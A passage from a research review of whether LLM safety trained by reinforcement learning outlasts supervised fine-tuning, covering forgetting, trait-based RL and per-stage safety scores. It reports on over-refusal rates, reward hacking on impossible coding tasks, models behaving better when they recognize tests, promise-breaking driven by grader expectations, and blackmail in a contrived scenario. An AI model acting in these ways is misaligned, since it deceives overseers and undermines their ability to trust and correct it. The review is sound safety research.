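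This resembles Jia and colleagues' finding that SFT works better on text to which the model already assigns high probability, but here the benefit is that more safety survives. Within each SFT setting, safety targets that were more probable under the original model were associated with smaller losses of safety, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. The correlation was only 0.28 when pooled across settings, so familiarity explains at most part of the effect. The on-policy preference pairs helped less, lowering the harmful rate after fine-tuning by 2 to 4 points in each of the three DPO models, and some of that reduction could be due to the change in how Zhang and colleagues selected the answers.

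Robustness to prefilling does not seem to carry over to these tests. When Zhang and colleagues added recovery examples to the SFT data for Llama-3-8B, the model gave more harmful answers both before and after benign fine-tuning, whichever style of refusal they used. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested Gemma-2-9b-it with prefilled answers over the course of fine-tuning on Alpaca, and found that the fine-tuning quickly undid the protection from recovery training. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama-2 held up well under benign fine-tuning, but that test used summarization data and no prefilling.

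## Does reinforcement learning generalize further than imitation?

Kim and colleagues explain TARS's lead by saying that imitation overfits while reinforcement learning adapts, a claim also made about language models in general. Researchers have tested it mostly on puzzles, mathematics and navigation, where a program can check the answers. On those tasks, SFT on narrow data generalizes worse than online RL. But later studies kept SFT's loss the same and closed most or all of the gap by changing the examples or training for longer.

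An early version of the claim was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is online RL with a reward model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT models but gave less varied answers.

### New rules at test time

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, on two tasks. In a card game called GeneralPoints, the model gets four cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. In V-IRL, it follows written directions through real city streets, recognizing landmarks and choosing a move at each step. Each task has a text-only version and one with images.

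Each task has a rule that can change while the underlying skill stays the same. In the card task, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 at test time. In the navigation task, the training moves were compass directions and the test moves were relative ones, such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule, so it contained all the information needed to solve the task.

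Both training runs started from the same SFT model and used equal compute, one for more SFT and the other for PPO. During RL, a program checked each answer and returned comments, and the model could try again. The table shows results under the new rules, measured by games solved in the card task and correct steps in the navigation task.

| Task under the new rule | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
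|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL's gains here are modest, between 3 and 11 points. The gap between RL and SFT in all four rows comes mainly from SFT damaging an ability the starting model already had, overwhelmingly so in navigation. RL's gains were larger when the images changed and the rules did not. After training on black suits only, the RL model solved 41.2% of games with red suits, up from 23.6%, while the SFT model fell to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, success on routes in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

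Some of RL's advantage also depended on giving the model repeated attempts at each problem. In the text card game, RL with a single attempt per problem improved performance under the new rule by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten attempts and the same compute. Practice at correcting mistakes seems to have helped a lot, and the SFT examples gave the model less of it.

RL also needed SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer to reward. Too much SFT was also harmful. When RL started from a heavily tuned SFT model, it could not restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in safety training, where a heavier initial round of SFT led to a worse result after RL.

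### Staying close to the starting model

The main explanation for why SFT does so much more damage comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with SFT or GRPO on the same prompts, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and there was no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models with equal accuracy on the new task. The RL models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a lot, most steeply in mathematics.

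The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small test network, a curve fitted to the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. In the language models, it explained 71%. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, explaining 34% to 58% of the variation in the small network.

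On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small because it only reweights answers that the model already gives. For a reward of 0 or 1, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi:\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=1} \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

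where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Among all the policies that always earn the reward, training finds the one closest to the start.

Take a model that responds to some harmful request in one of three ways. It complies with probability 0.6, refuses politely with probability 0.3, and refuses in canned words with probability 0.1. Several kinds of training can stop it from complying:

| Training | Complies | Polite refusal | Canned refusal | KL from start |
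|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| SFT on the canned refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 | ln 10 = 2.30 |
| SFT on the polite refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | ln 3.33 = 1.20 |
| Reward for any refusal | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | ln 2.5 = 0.92 |

SFT on the canned refusal multiplies the probability of that answer by ten, which gives a divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A reward for any refusal scores both wordings equally, so their ratio can stay at three to one. Each then becomes 2.5 times as likely, and the divergence is $0.75 \ln 2.5 + 0.25 \ln 2.5 = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$. Any other split gives a larger divergence, such as 1.06 for an even one. Actual gradient steps may favor the wording that is already more common, but even a model that ended up with only polite refusals would have a divergence of 1.20, about half that of the model trained on the canned text.

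All three trained models are equally safe on this request. The extra distance in the canned case comes entirely from wording, and by this account it puts the model's other abilities at risk without making the model any safer.

(The theorem and the example use the divergence of the new model from the old. The 96% figure uses the opposite direction, which would be infinite here because compliance has fallen to exactly zero. Real models never quite reach zero, and in the small network the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.)

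SFT could also reach 0.92 if its examples contained three polite refusals for every canned one. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea in the small network, whose task was to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one. Many labelings are correct in this task, so the researchers calculated which correct labeling would move the network least. The network forgot less after SFT on those labels than after RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

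They then tested two differences between RL and SFT separately. RL trains on the model's own answers, and it makes bad answers less likely. On the chemistry questions, a method that only imitated the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that also makes bad answers less likely but here used fixed answers from outside sources, behaved much like SFT. The difference therefore came from training on the model's own answers.

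The KL account fits the losses in Chu and colleagues' experiments better than the gains. It predicts forgetting, and a model that can no longer use the rule in its prompt has forgotten something. But it gives no particular reason to expect RL to improve performance under a rule the model never practiced.

### What the SFT examples left out

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, examined what the SFT models had stopped doing. They used the same card game, along with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts for Sokoban always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts replaced these with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. As in the earlier work, SFT models scored close to zero on the new versions.

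A further test used a trick version of Sokoban in which the prompt specified numbers but the scoring accepted only the original words. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of these puzzles, but 0% of those where the scoring accepted the specified numbers. So the model could still play Sokoban, but had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues varied the instructions across training examples. In each example, four random words stood for the four moves, and the prompt listed which word meant which move. In the card game, the values of the face cards changed between examples. They also tried adding written reasoning to the example answers. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

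| Test | SFT, answers only | SFT, varied prompts | SFT, reasoning | SFT, both | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, as trained | 98% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Sokoban, arbitrary symbols | 0% | 84% | 22% | 100% | 55% |
| Sokoban, larger grid, two boxes | 19% | 9% | 28% | 40% | 10% |
| Cards, faces count as 5 | 23% | 71% | 90% | 93% | 80% |
| Cards, faces count as 11, 12, 13 | 6% | 7% | 86% | 89% | 80% |

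Varied prompts fixed the problem of new names but did not help with harder puzzles. They also did almost nothing in the last row, the rule change that Chu and colleagues used. That test requires arithmetic with numbers larger than any in the training games, and the improvement there came from the written reasoning. The fixed prompt was therefore only one of at least two causes of SFT's original failure.

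The comparison somewhat favors SFT. The RL baseline was weak in some cases. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on. For every method, Lin and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest average test score, which can hide a decline later in training. More importantly, the reasoning in the SFT examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on each task, and they kept only its correct answers. Reward therefore influenced the SFT models indirectly, through the examples they imitated.

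### As many answers as RL gets

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that RL and SFT also often differ in how many answers they use per prompt. Their GRPO runs sampled eight, whereas an SFT dataset often contains only one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average score on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics. RL raised this score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem, written by the larger Qwen3-14B, raised it to only 34.9. SFT on answers from the RL-trained model instead raised it to 38.7.

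They then ran SFT on as many answers as RL had used, about 138,000. Nearly 99,000 of these were wrong, but including them still helped, perhaps because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps.

| Training, with equal numbers of answers | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, all answers from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
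| SFT, half from each | 42.9* |
| SFT, all answers from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |

The asterisk marks a mixture that the study labels inconsistently, and 70% of its answers, rather than half, may come from the RL-trained model. The standard errors are about 0.4 and don't include variation between training runs, so the 44.4 is a tie with RL. Results for Qwen3-8B-Base were similar, with 42.5 for RL, 42.6 for the best SFT mixture and 39.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers alone. More answers were therefore not enough unless they came largely from a model close to the one being trained, as Jia and colleagues found for safety data. Repeating a smaller set of answers until the compute matched also worked less well.

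Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had a language model label the solution methods and found 138. When they removed from the training data the answers that used rare methods, the trained model used such methods in 40 correct MMLU-Pro answers, compared with 108 when they kept those answers in.

Part of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning. With one answer per problem, the model that imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. A score so far below chance suggests that the scoring program often could not find an answer in the expected format. MMLU-Pro and a close variant of it account for about 6 of the 8.9 points between that model and the RL model.

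### Longer training, and a cost in safety

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some SFT experiments had stopped training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions from Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. They made eight passes over the data, each taking 80 steps. The scores below are averages over three runs on tasks outside mathematics.

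| Test | Start | Step 20 | Step 80 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

After eight passes of SFT on mathematics, the model was better at both coding and instruction following than at the start. After one pass, coding had barely improved and instruction following had got worse, so a researcher who stopped there would have missed the later gains. Early in training, the model wrote very long, repetitive responses, which became shorter as performance recovered.

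Longer training helped only with good examples and a capable model. Training on human-written solutions of uneven quality to the same problems lowered the coding score to 20.4%. Training on reasoning examples from a simple arithmetic game raised the score to 43.8%, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking carry over to other subjects. A 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, though the two runs did not use equal compute.

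The same training made the models less safe. On HEx-PHI, the attack success rate rose substantially in all three base models, even though the training data was only mathematics. The increase was much smaller when the training examples contained only the final solutions, without the reasoning. The models often began with a warning, then justified complying by treating the request as educational, and finally gave harmful details with caveats. An automatic detector found this kind of rationalizing in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. The detector counts certain phrases, so longer reasoning is more likely to trigger it, but its detection rate closely tracked the attack success rate across checkpoints.

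These models had no prior post-training, so the tendency to refuse that they lost came from pretraining. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned to persist through obstacles and came to treat refusal as another one. If so, this is also generalization, and a method that generalizes further on ordinary tasks is not necessarily safer.

### Reward, on-policy data or varied prompts

The replies leave little reason to think that the training loss has to include a reward. In two of the studies, SFT matched RL on most tests without one. But the best SFT examples in both came from models trained with RL, and Ren and colleagues used a program to discard wrong solutions, so something still had to decide which answers were good. In mathematics, a program can do this almost perfectly. In safety training, the judge is usually a classifier or another language model, and a model that generalizes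 well from the judge's decisions will also generalize from the mistaken ones.

Varied prompts matter most for distribution shift. If every harmful request in a safety dataset is blunt and in English, a model can learn to refuse only requests that look like that, much as the Sokoban models learned to ignore the list of moves. Adding disguised requests, requests in other languages and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would make this shortcut less useful. But prompt variety cannot explain TARS's lead over SFT, because Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for both. Their SFT model imitated DeepSeek-R1, a much larger outside model, and imitating an outside model was the weakest form of SFT in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

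The clearest support for on-policy data is that it reduces forgetting, which matters when a safety-trained model is fine-tuned later. If the KL account extends to refusals, the model should lose less of its safety when developers teach it a new task by RL than by SFT. This is still a prediction, because Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure refusals. It is also only about the method of later training, and does not imply that safety taught by RL is harder to remove. That safety may be easier to remove if RL moved the model only a short way from one that complied with harmful requests.

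One experiment could separate the effect of the data from that of the training process. Researchers would sample as many answers from a finished RL model as its training had used, train the starting model on them with SFT, and then attack both models. Hou and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for mathematics, without the attacks, and got scores of 43.7 and 43.8. None of these studies tried it with refusals. If both models resisted the attacks equally well, that would mean TARS's robustness comes from the answers it learned from, and that other developers could copy it by imitation.

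## Does good behavior taught by reinforcement reach new situations and resist harmful training?

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the largest test of whether good behavior taught by RL carries over to new situations. The researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model then did better on most of 53 outside evaluations, and prompts that told it to behave badly had less effect on it. The evidence on whether the model resists harmful fine-tuning is weaker, because the comparison model in that test had no RL at all. The researchers didn't train any comparison model on the same conversations with SFT, so the results don't show whether SFT would have worked as well.

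In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. This led Jagadeesh and colleagues to ask whether good behavior spreads too. They first compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, above the range of −0.019 to 0.029 expected by chance. Models that behaved well on one evaluation therefore tended to behave well on others, though only weakly.

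### Traits, domains and rubrics

The training data target fifteen traits, which fall roughly into five groups:

- Honesty: truthfulness, and metacognitive transparency (showing assumptions and uncertainty so that a person can inspect them)
- Oversight: corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown)
- Caution: downside-aware planning, option-preserving patience, bounded initiative, and constraint-honest pragmatism (pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules)
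- Treatment of people: power-asymmetry awareness, anti-hierarchy governance, universalizable fairness, human-protective helpfulness and de-escalatory firmness
- Usefulness: situational attunement, dense usefulness and controlled exploration

There are also twelve domains: art and music, business, creative writing, education, engineering, games, health, law and governance, mathematics, AI research, national security, and scientific research. To make each example, a language model receives one trait and one domain and writes a realistic conversation in which neither generic helpfulness nor a blanket refusal is good enough. Each conversation comes with a rubric listing what a good answer should do and avoid.

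In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier. Under the rubric, the model should retract the claim clearly, invent no citations, separate the evidence on Crohn's from that on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims the user can check.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of RL compute. They trained the baseline only on a standard mix of RL data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of that mix with the trait conversations and rewarded beneficial behavior in them. Any difference between the models should therefore come from that 5%.

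They do not name the model, and their error estimates cover variation between test samples but not between training runs. The trait model also scored 7.1 percentage points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and it's not obvious why conversations about traits would have that effect. If some of that gain comes from variation between training runs, some of the smaller alignment gains could too.

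### New topics, familiar traits

The trait model scored 0.607 on new conversations of the kind it had trained on, and the baseline scored 0.406. All seven traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues measured improved, by 0.144 (metacognitive transparency) to 0.237 (anti-hierarchy governance).

The 53 outside evaluations cover topics including deception, scheming, safety, health advice and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). The trait model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After a correction for running many tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

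Two further models were trained to test whether these gains came from overlap between training and testing topics. The first was trained on trait conversations from every domain except health and science, and it still improved on health and mental-health evaluations. The second was trained only on health conversations. Across 19 evaluations outside health, it beat the baseline on 17, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

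These controls ensure that the model is trained and tested on different topics, but the traits stay the same. For example, a model that learned to retract a false medical claim may then have to admit it can't solve a coding task. The subject is new, but both tasks require honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits underlie many kinds of aligned behavior.

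Another control model was trained on the same multi-domain trait conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait model improved significantly on seven. The benefit therefore depended on which behavior was rewarded, not on the conversations alone.

### Refusals and the expectation of being graded

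Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment evaluations, the trait model refused 23.9% of the time and the baseline 13.2%. In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. To see how much improvement remained without refusals, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on prompts that both had answered. The table gives some of the results. Higher scores are better.

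| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline → trait RL | Score when both answer, baseline → trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 27.3% → 37.4% | 0.549 → 0.551 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% → 17.7% | 0.613 → 0.610 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 13.5% → 24.1% | 0.792 → 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% → 40.0% | 0.874 → 1.000 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% → 8.5% | 0.338 → 0.417 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% → 1.7% | 0.145 → 0.364 |

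The trait model was better on 19 of 20 evaluations by this measure, with an average gain of 0.110. The average gain was 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measure the trained traits directly, but only 0.06 on the other 13. On scheming and on deception in written reasoning, the gain nearly disappears. Refusing may well be the right response in such tests, but the result is no evidence that the model handles the tasks more honestly when it attempts them.

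The improvement on impossible coding tasks has nothing to do with refusals. It may depend on the test setup, though, because the two models misbehaved at nearly equal rates, 49.7% and 47.3%, in a separate measurement on such tasks.

A model might also behave better only when a prompt looks like a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real ChatGPT-style traffic, which makes them harder to recognize as tests. The trait model did better on 14 of those 16, but by an average of only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real conversations may leave less to improve, but the gap could also arise if part of the gain came from recognizing tests, which Jagadeesh and colleagues do not rule out.

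*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines a related possibility, that a model behaves honestly after RL because it expects a grader to reward honesty. The experiment used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is further training on generated documents instead of chat examples. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, and others a grader that rewards honesty. A checkpoint from late in RL training broke an explicit promise far more often after training on the first kind, in 87% of cases by the end. Nobody has run this test on the trait model, so its honesty could depend on a similar expectation.

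### Harmful personas and selective persistence

Jagadeesh and colleagues next tested the trained models under distribution shift by trying to push them toward bad behavior with prompts. They began each conversation with a persona, a description of a character for the model to adopt. One persona gave misleading and overconfident medical guidance, another drew out mental-health responses that OpenAI disallows, and a third was a careful medical adviser. The scores are averages over five health and mental-health evaluations.

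| Persona | Baseline | Trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental-health | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 points (64%) and the trait model's by 0.119 points (26%), a difference of 0.132 points (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.212). Under the mental-health persona, the baseline lost 0.211 points and the trait model lost 0.032. This baseline had received the same amount of RL as the trait model, so the result reflects the traits rather than RL in general.

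The helpful persona raised both scores by about 0.09. In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues call this pattern "selective persistence", meaning that the model becomes harder to steer toward harm but stays as easy to steer toward good behavior. Testing the helpful persona is useful because a model that ignored all personas would also resist the harmful ones.

The evidence for this selectivity is thin, however. The only helpful persona was meant to be cautious and open about uncertainty, which is close to what the reward had already taught. A harder test would be a harmless instruction that conflicts with the traits. In one of the study's examples, which comes close to this, a user whose eyes itch every spring asks for a definite answer and no list of possibilities. The baseline answers that it is hay fever. The trait model answers that hay fever fits best but that it can't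 diagnose the user for certain online. Many people would prefer the second answer, but it follows the instruction a little less closely. The blog post also describes the model as harder to steer toward deception and reward hacking, but the published persona scores cover only health and mental health.

### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

For the fine-tuning test, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, using the same data and compute. One was the trait model, and the other was a model from before any RL, not the baseline from the earlier experiments. The table shows how far each score fell.

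| Evaluation | Pre-RL model | Trait RL model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The first two rows measure medical answers, which the fine-tuning targeted directly. The trait model resisted only slightly better there, losing 0.07 less on average, compared with 0.26 less in the other three rows. RL did little to stop the model from learning to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to the rest of its behavior. Unlike most of the fine-tuning experiments in the earlier sections, this test doesn't measure whether the model kept refusing harmful requests.

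The comparison model had no RL, so the trait reward may not be what helped. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any RL might entrench aligned behavior, and that their experiment can't separate this effect from that of the trait reward. Fine-tuning the compute-matched baseline on the same advice would have separated them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) incorrectly cites the result as a comparison with a compute-matched baseline.

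The length of fine-tuning could matter too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open-source models for emergent misalignment and found it consistently across repeated runs in only two. It appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. So a model that reaches this stage more slowly can look resistant if researchers measure it only at the end of a fixed amount of training. Jagadeesh and colleagues report scores before and after fine-tuning but not in between, and they list longer fine-tuning runs among the tests still to do.

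No one seems to have replicated the study. The closest later experiment, by Khursheed and colleagues, used a different training recipe and kind of pressure. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, using SDF, SFT and then RL with a language model as judge. They then applied RL that rewarded answering harmful requests in a disguised form. After 60 steps, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests and the original model to 82%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

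A version whose constitution left out the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so the delay did not come from the specific value that the later training targeted. This makes it more plausible that some of the persistence in OpenAI's experiment is also a general effect of extra training. But the results are hard to compare, because Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the harmful behavior itself, while Jagadeesh and colleagues found most of their protection in behavior that the fine-tuning had not targeted.

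### Would imitation have done the same?

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of SFT may bring out a good persona only shallowly, while RL on beneficial traits entrenches it. Their experiments don't test this, and neither do those of Khursheed and colleagues. Some of the latter's harmful-request runs started from models trained only with SFT and others from models that had also been through RL, but their main results pool the two.

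The control with the helpfulness reward shows that the useful information came from the rubrics, but rubrics can also guide imitation, for example by selecting the answers in rejection sampling. If an SFT model trained that way generalized equally well and its good behavior persisted as well, the rubrics and the choice of answers would explain the result, rather than reinforcement learning. This is why the missing comparison matters.

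Some evidence suggests that imitation can spread good behavior widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored the alignment of broadly misaligned models by fine-tuning them on a few hundred harmless examples. The models had behaved well until an earlier, narrow fine-tuning made them misaligned, so the examples may have revived old behavior more than they taught anything new. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic mention that the same sets of prompts had similar effects in SFT and in RL. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, a news report on OpenAI's study, notes that nobody has directly compared OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's.

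It is less clear whether good behavior taught by SFT also persists. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again, so the protection had depended on a superficial feature of the data.

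## Which stage of training does a released model's safety come from?

A released model has usually gone through pretraining, SFT, preference optimization and then RL, so its safety could come from any of these stages. When researchers have measured the stages separately, most of the final safety score was usually in place after SFT, with one long RL run on an open model being a large exception. These scores are a poor measure of depth because, even if two models refuse equally often after SFT, later training can reduce refusals much more in one than in the other.

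### Gemini without its later training

The most direct evidence for SFT comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026. The company's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, fine-tuned them on Gemini's SFT data and stopped there. It then compared them with the production models, which had also been through RL, on five sets of tests:

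- ODCV, a benchmark of whether an agent breaks its constraints to reach a goal
- Alignment dilemmas, where a language model judged whether Gemini chose wrongly and whether it noticed that it was in a test
- Unsafe answers to harmful requests, and over-refusal
- Reward hacking, in a task where the model had to speed up a program and could cheat the timing
- 50,000 anonymized user prompts, where language models looked for unwanted behavior in Gemini's reasoning and answers

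The SFT-only and production models scored about the same throughout, which the team had not expected. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It does not extend this claim to other model families, and it notes that future Gemini versions may differ.

A small net change can result from later training having opposing effects that roughly cancel out. For example, RL on mathematics or coding may weaken refusals while safety RL restores them. Testing this would require leaving out only the safety part of RL.

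Readers of the post raised other objections. One asked what counts as SFT, and whether it includes training on the outputs of a model that had special instructions in its prompt. This matters because SFT on another model's outputs can pass on what that model learned, including from RL. Another reader suggested that Gemini's safety RL may be weak, and that the alignment dilemmas may miss the properties that RL affects. If so, the result is about one company's RL and not about RL in general. A third asked how the pretrained models behaved before SFT. Without that baseline, the experiment can't separate SFT's contribution from pretraining's.

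A follow-up post from June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, partly answers the last question. It studies three unwanted traits that Gemini already has after SFT: blackmail in a contrived scenario, disbelief that the year is 2026, and negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the prompts the same and varied which teacher model wrote the answers.

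Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the SFT answers, but not when the answers were Olmo's original ones, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Pretraining had therefore not determined these two traits. Negative emotion depended little on which model wrote the answers. After SFT on Olmo data, Olmo's own base model also showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's, so pretraining probably contributed to that trait.

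The follow-up also strengthens the objection about the meaning of SFT, because the teacher was a finished Gemini model that had itself been through RL. Google DeepMind notes that a behavior is easier to pass on to later models once a teacher has it, for instance from RL. A new model could therefore acquire its safety during SFT even if RL on an older model first produced it.

### Safety scores along open pipelines

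The Allen Institute for AI releases its models' checkpoints from each stage of post-training, along with the data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) report each checkpoint's average score on six safety benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and refusing harmless requests lowers the average. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons in writing before it answers, and an Instruct version, which does not.

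| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

In the first three rows, the model was slightly safer after SFT than at the end of training. The two Think models start much lower and improve at each stage. After SFT, the 32B Think model scores 27 points below the 32B Instruct model, although both descend from the same base model and had the same kind of training. The training data is a likely reason. The Think models learned their answers to safety prompts from DeepSeek-R1, and a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scores only 63.6 on the same benchmarks.

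The stages also differ in how much safety data they contain. For Think 32B, about 86,000 of the 2.25 million SFT prompts came from safety datasets, as did about 12,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts. The RL data covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. A small change in safety during RL is not evidence that RL teaches safety poorly, because that stage was not designed to teach it. The Instruct models' RL data had no safety category either, so for them RL is more like a test of depth, showing whether safety survives benign fine-tuning. It held up fairly well, with safety scores falling 2.3 points at 7B and rising 0.6 at 32B.

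Some of the underlying scores changed much more than the averages. WildJailbreak, one of the six benchmarks, contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests written in a similar style. The table shows how often the 32B models refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones.

| Model and requests | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, harmful refused | 83.5% | 51.5% | 60.5% | |
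| Instruct, harmless answered | 86.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% | |
| Think, harmful refused | 17.6% | 17.5% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Think, harmless answered | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 92.3% |

DPO lowered the Instruct model's refusal rate on disguised harmful requests by 32 points, but its safety average fell by only 3.2 points, partly because the model also stopped refusing many harmless requests. The preference pairs may have caused the drop in refusals. Many of them take the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B, which, without reasoning, refuses only 25.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests. If Qwen3 32B also complied with many of the harmful requests in the preference data, DPO would have rewarded compliance. The DPO loss does not itself favor compliance, and pairs with safe preferred answers could have had the opposite effect.

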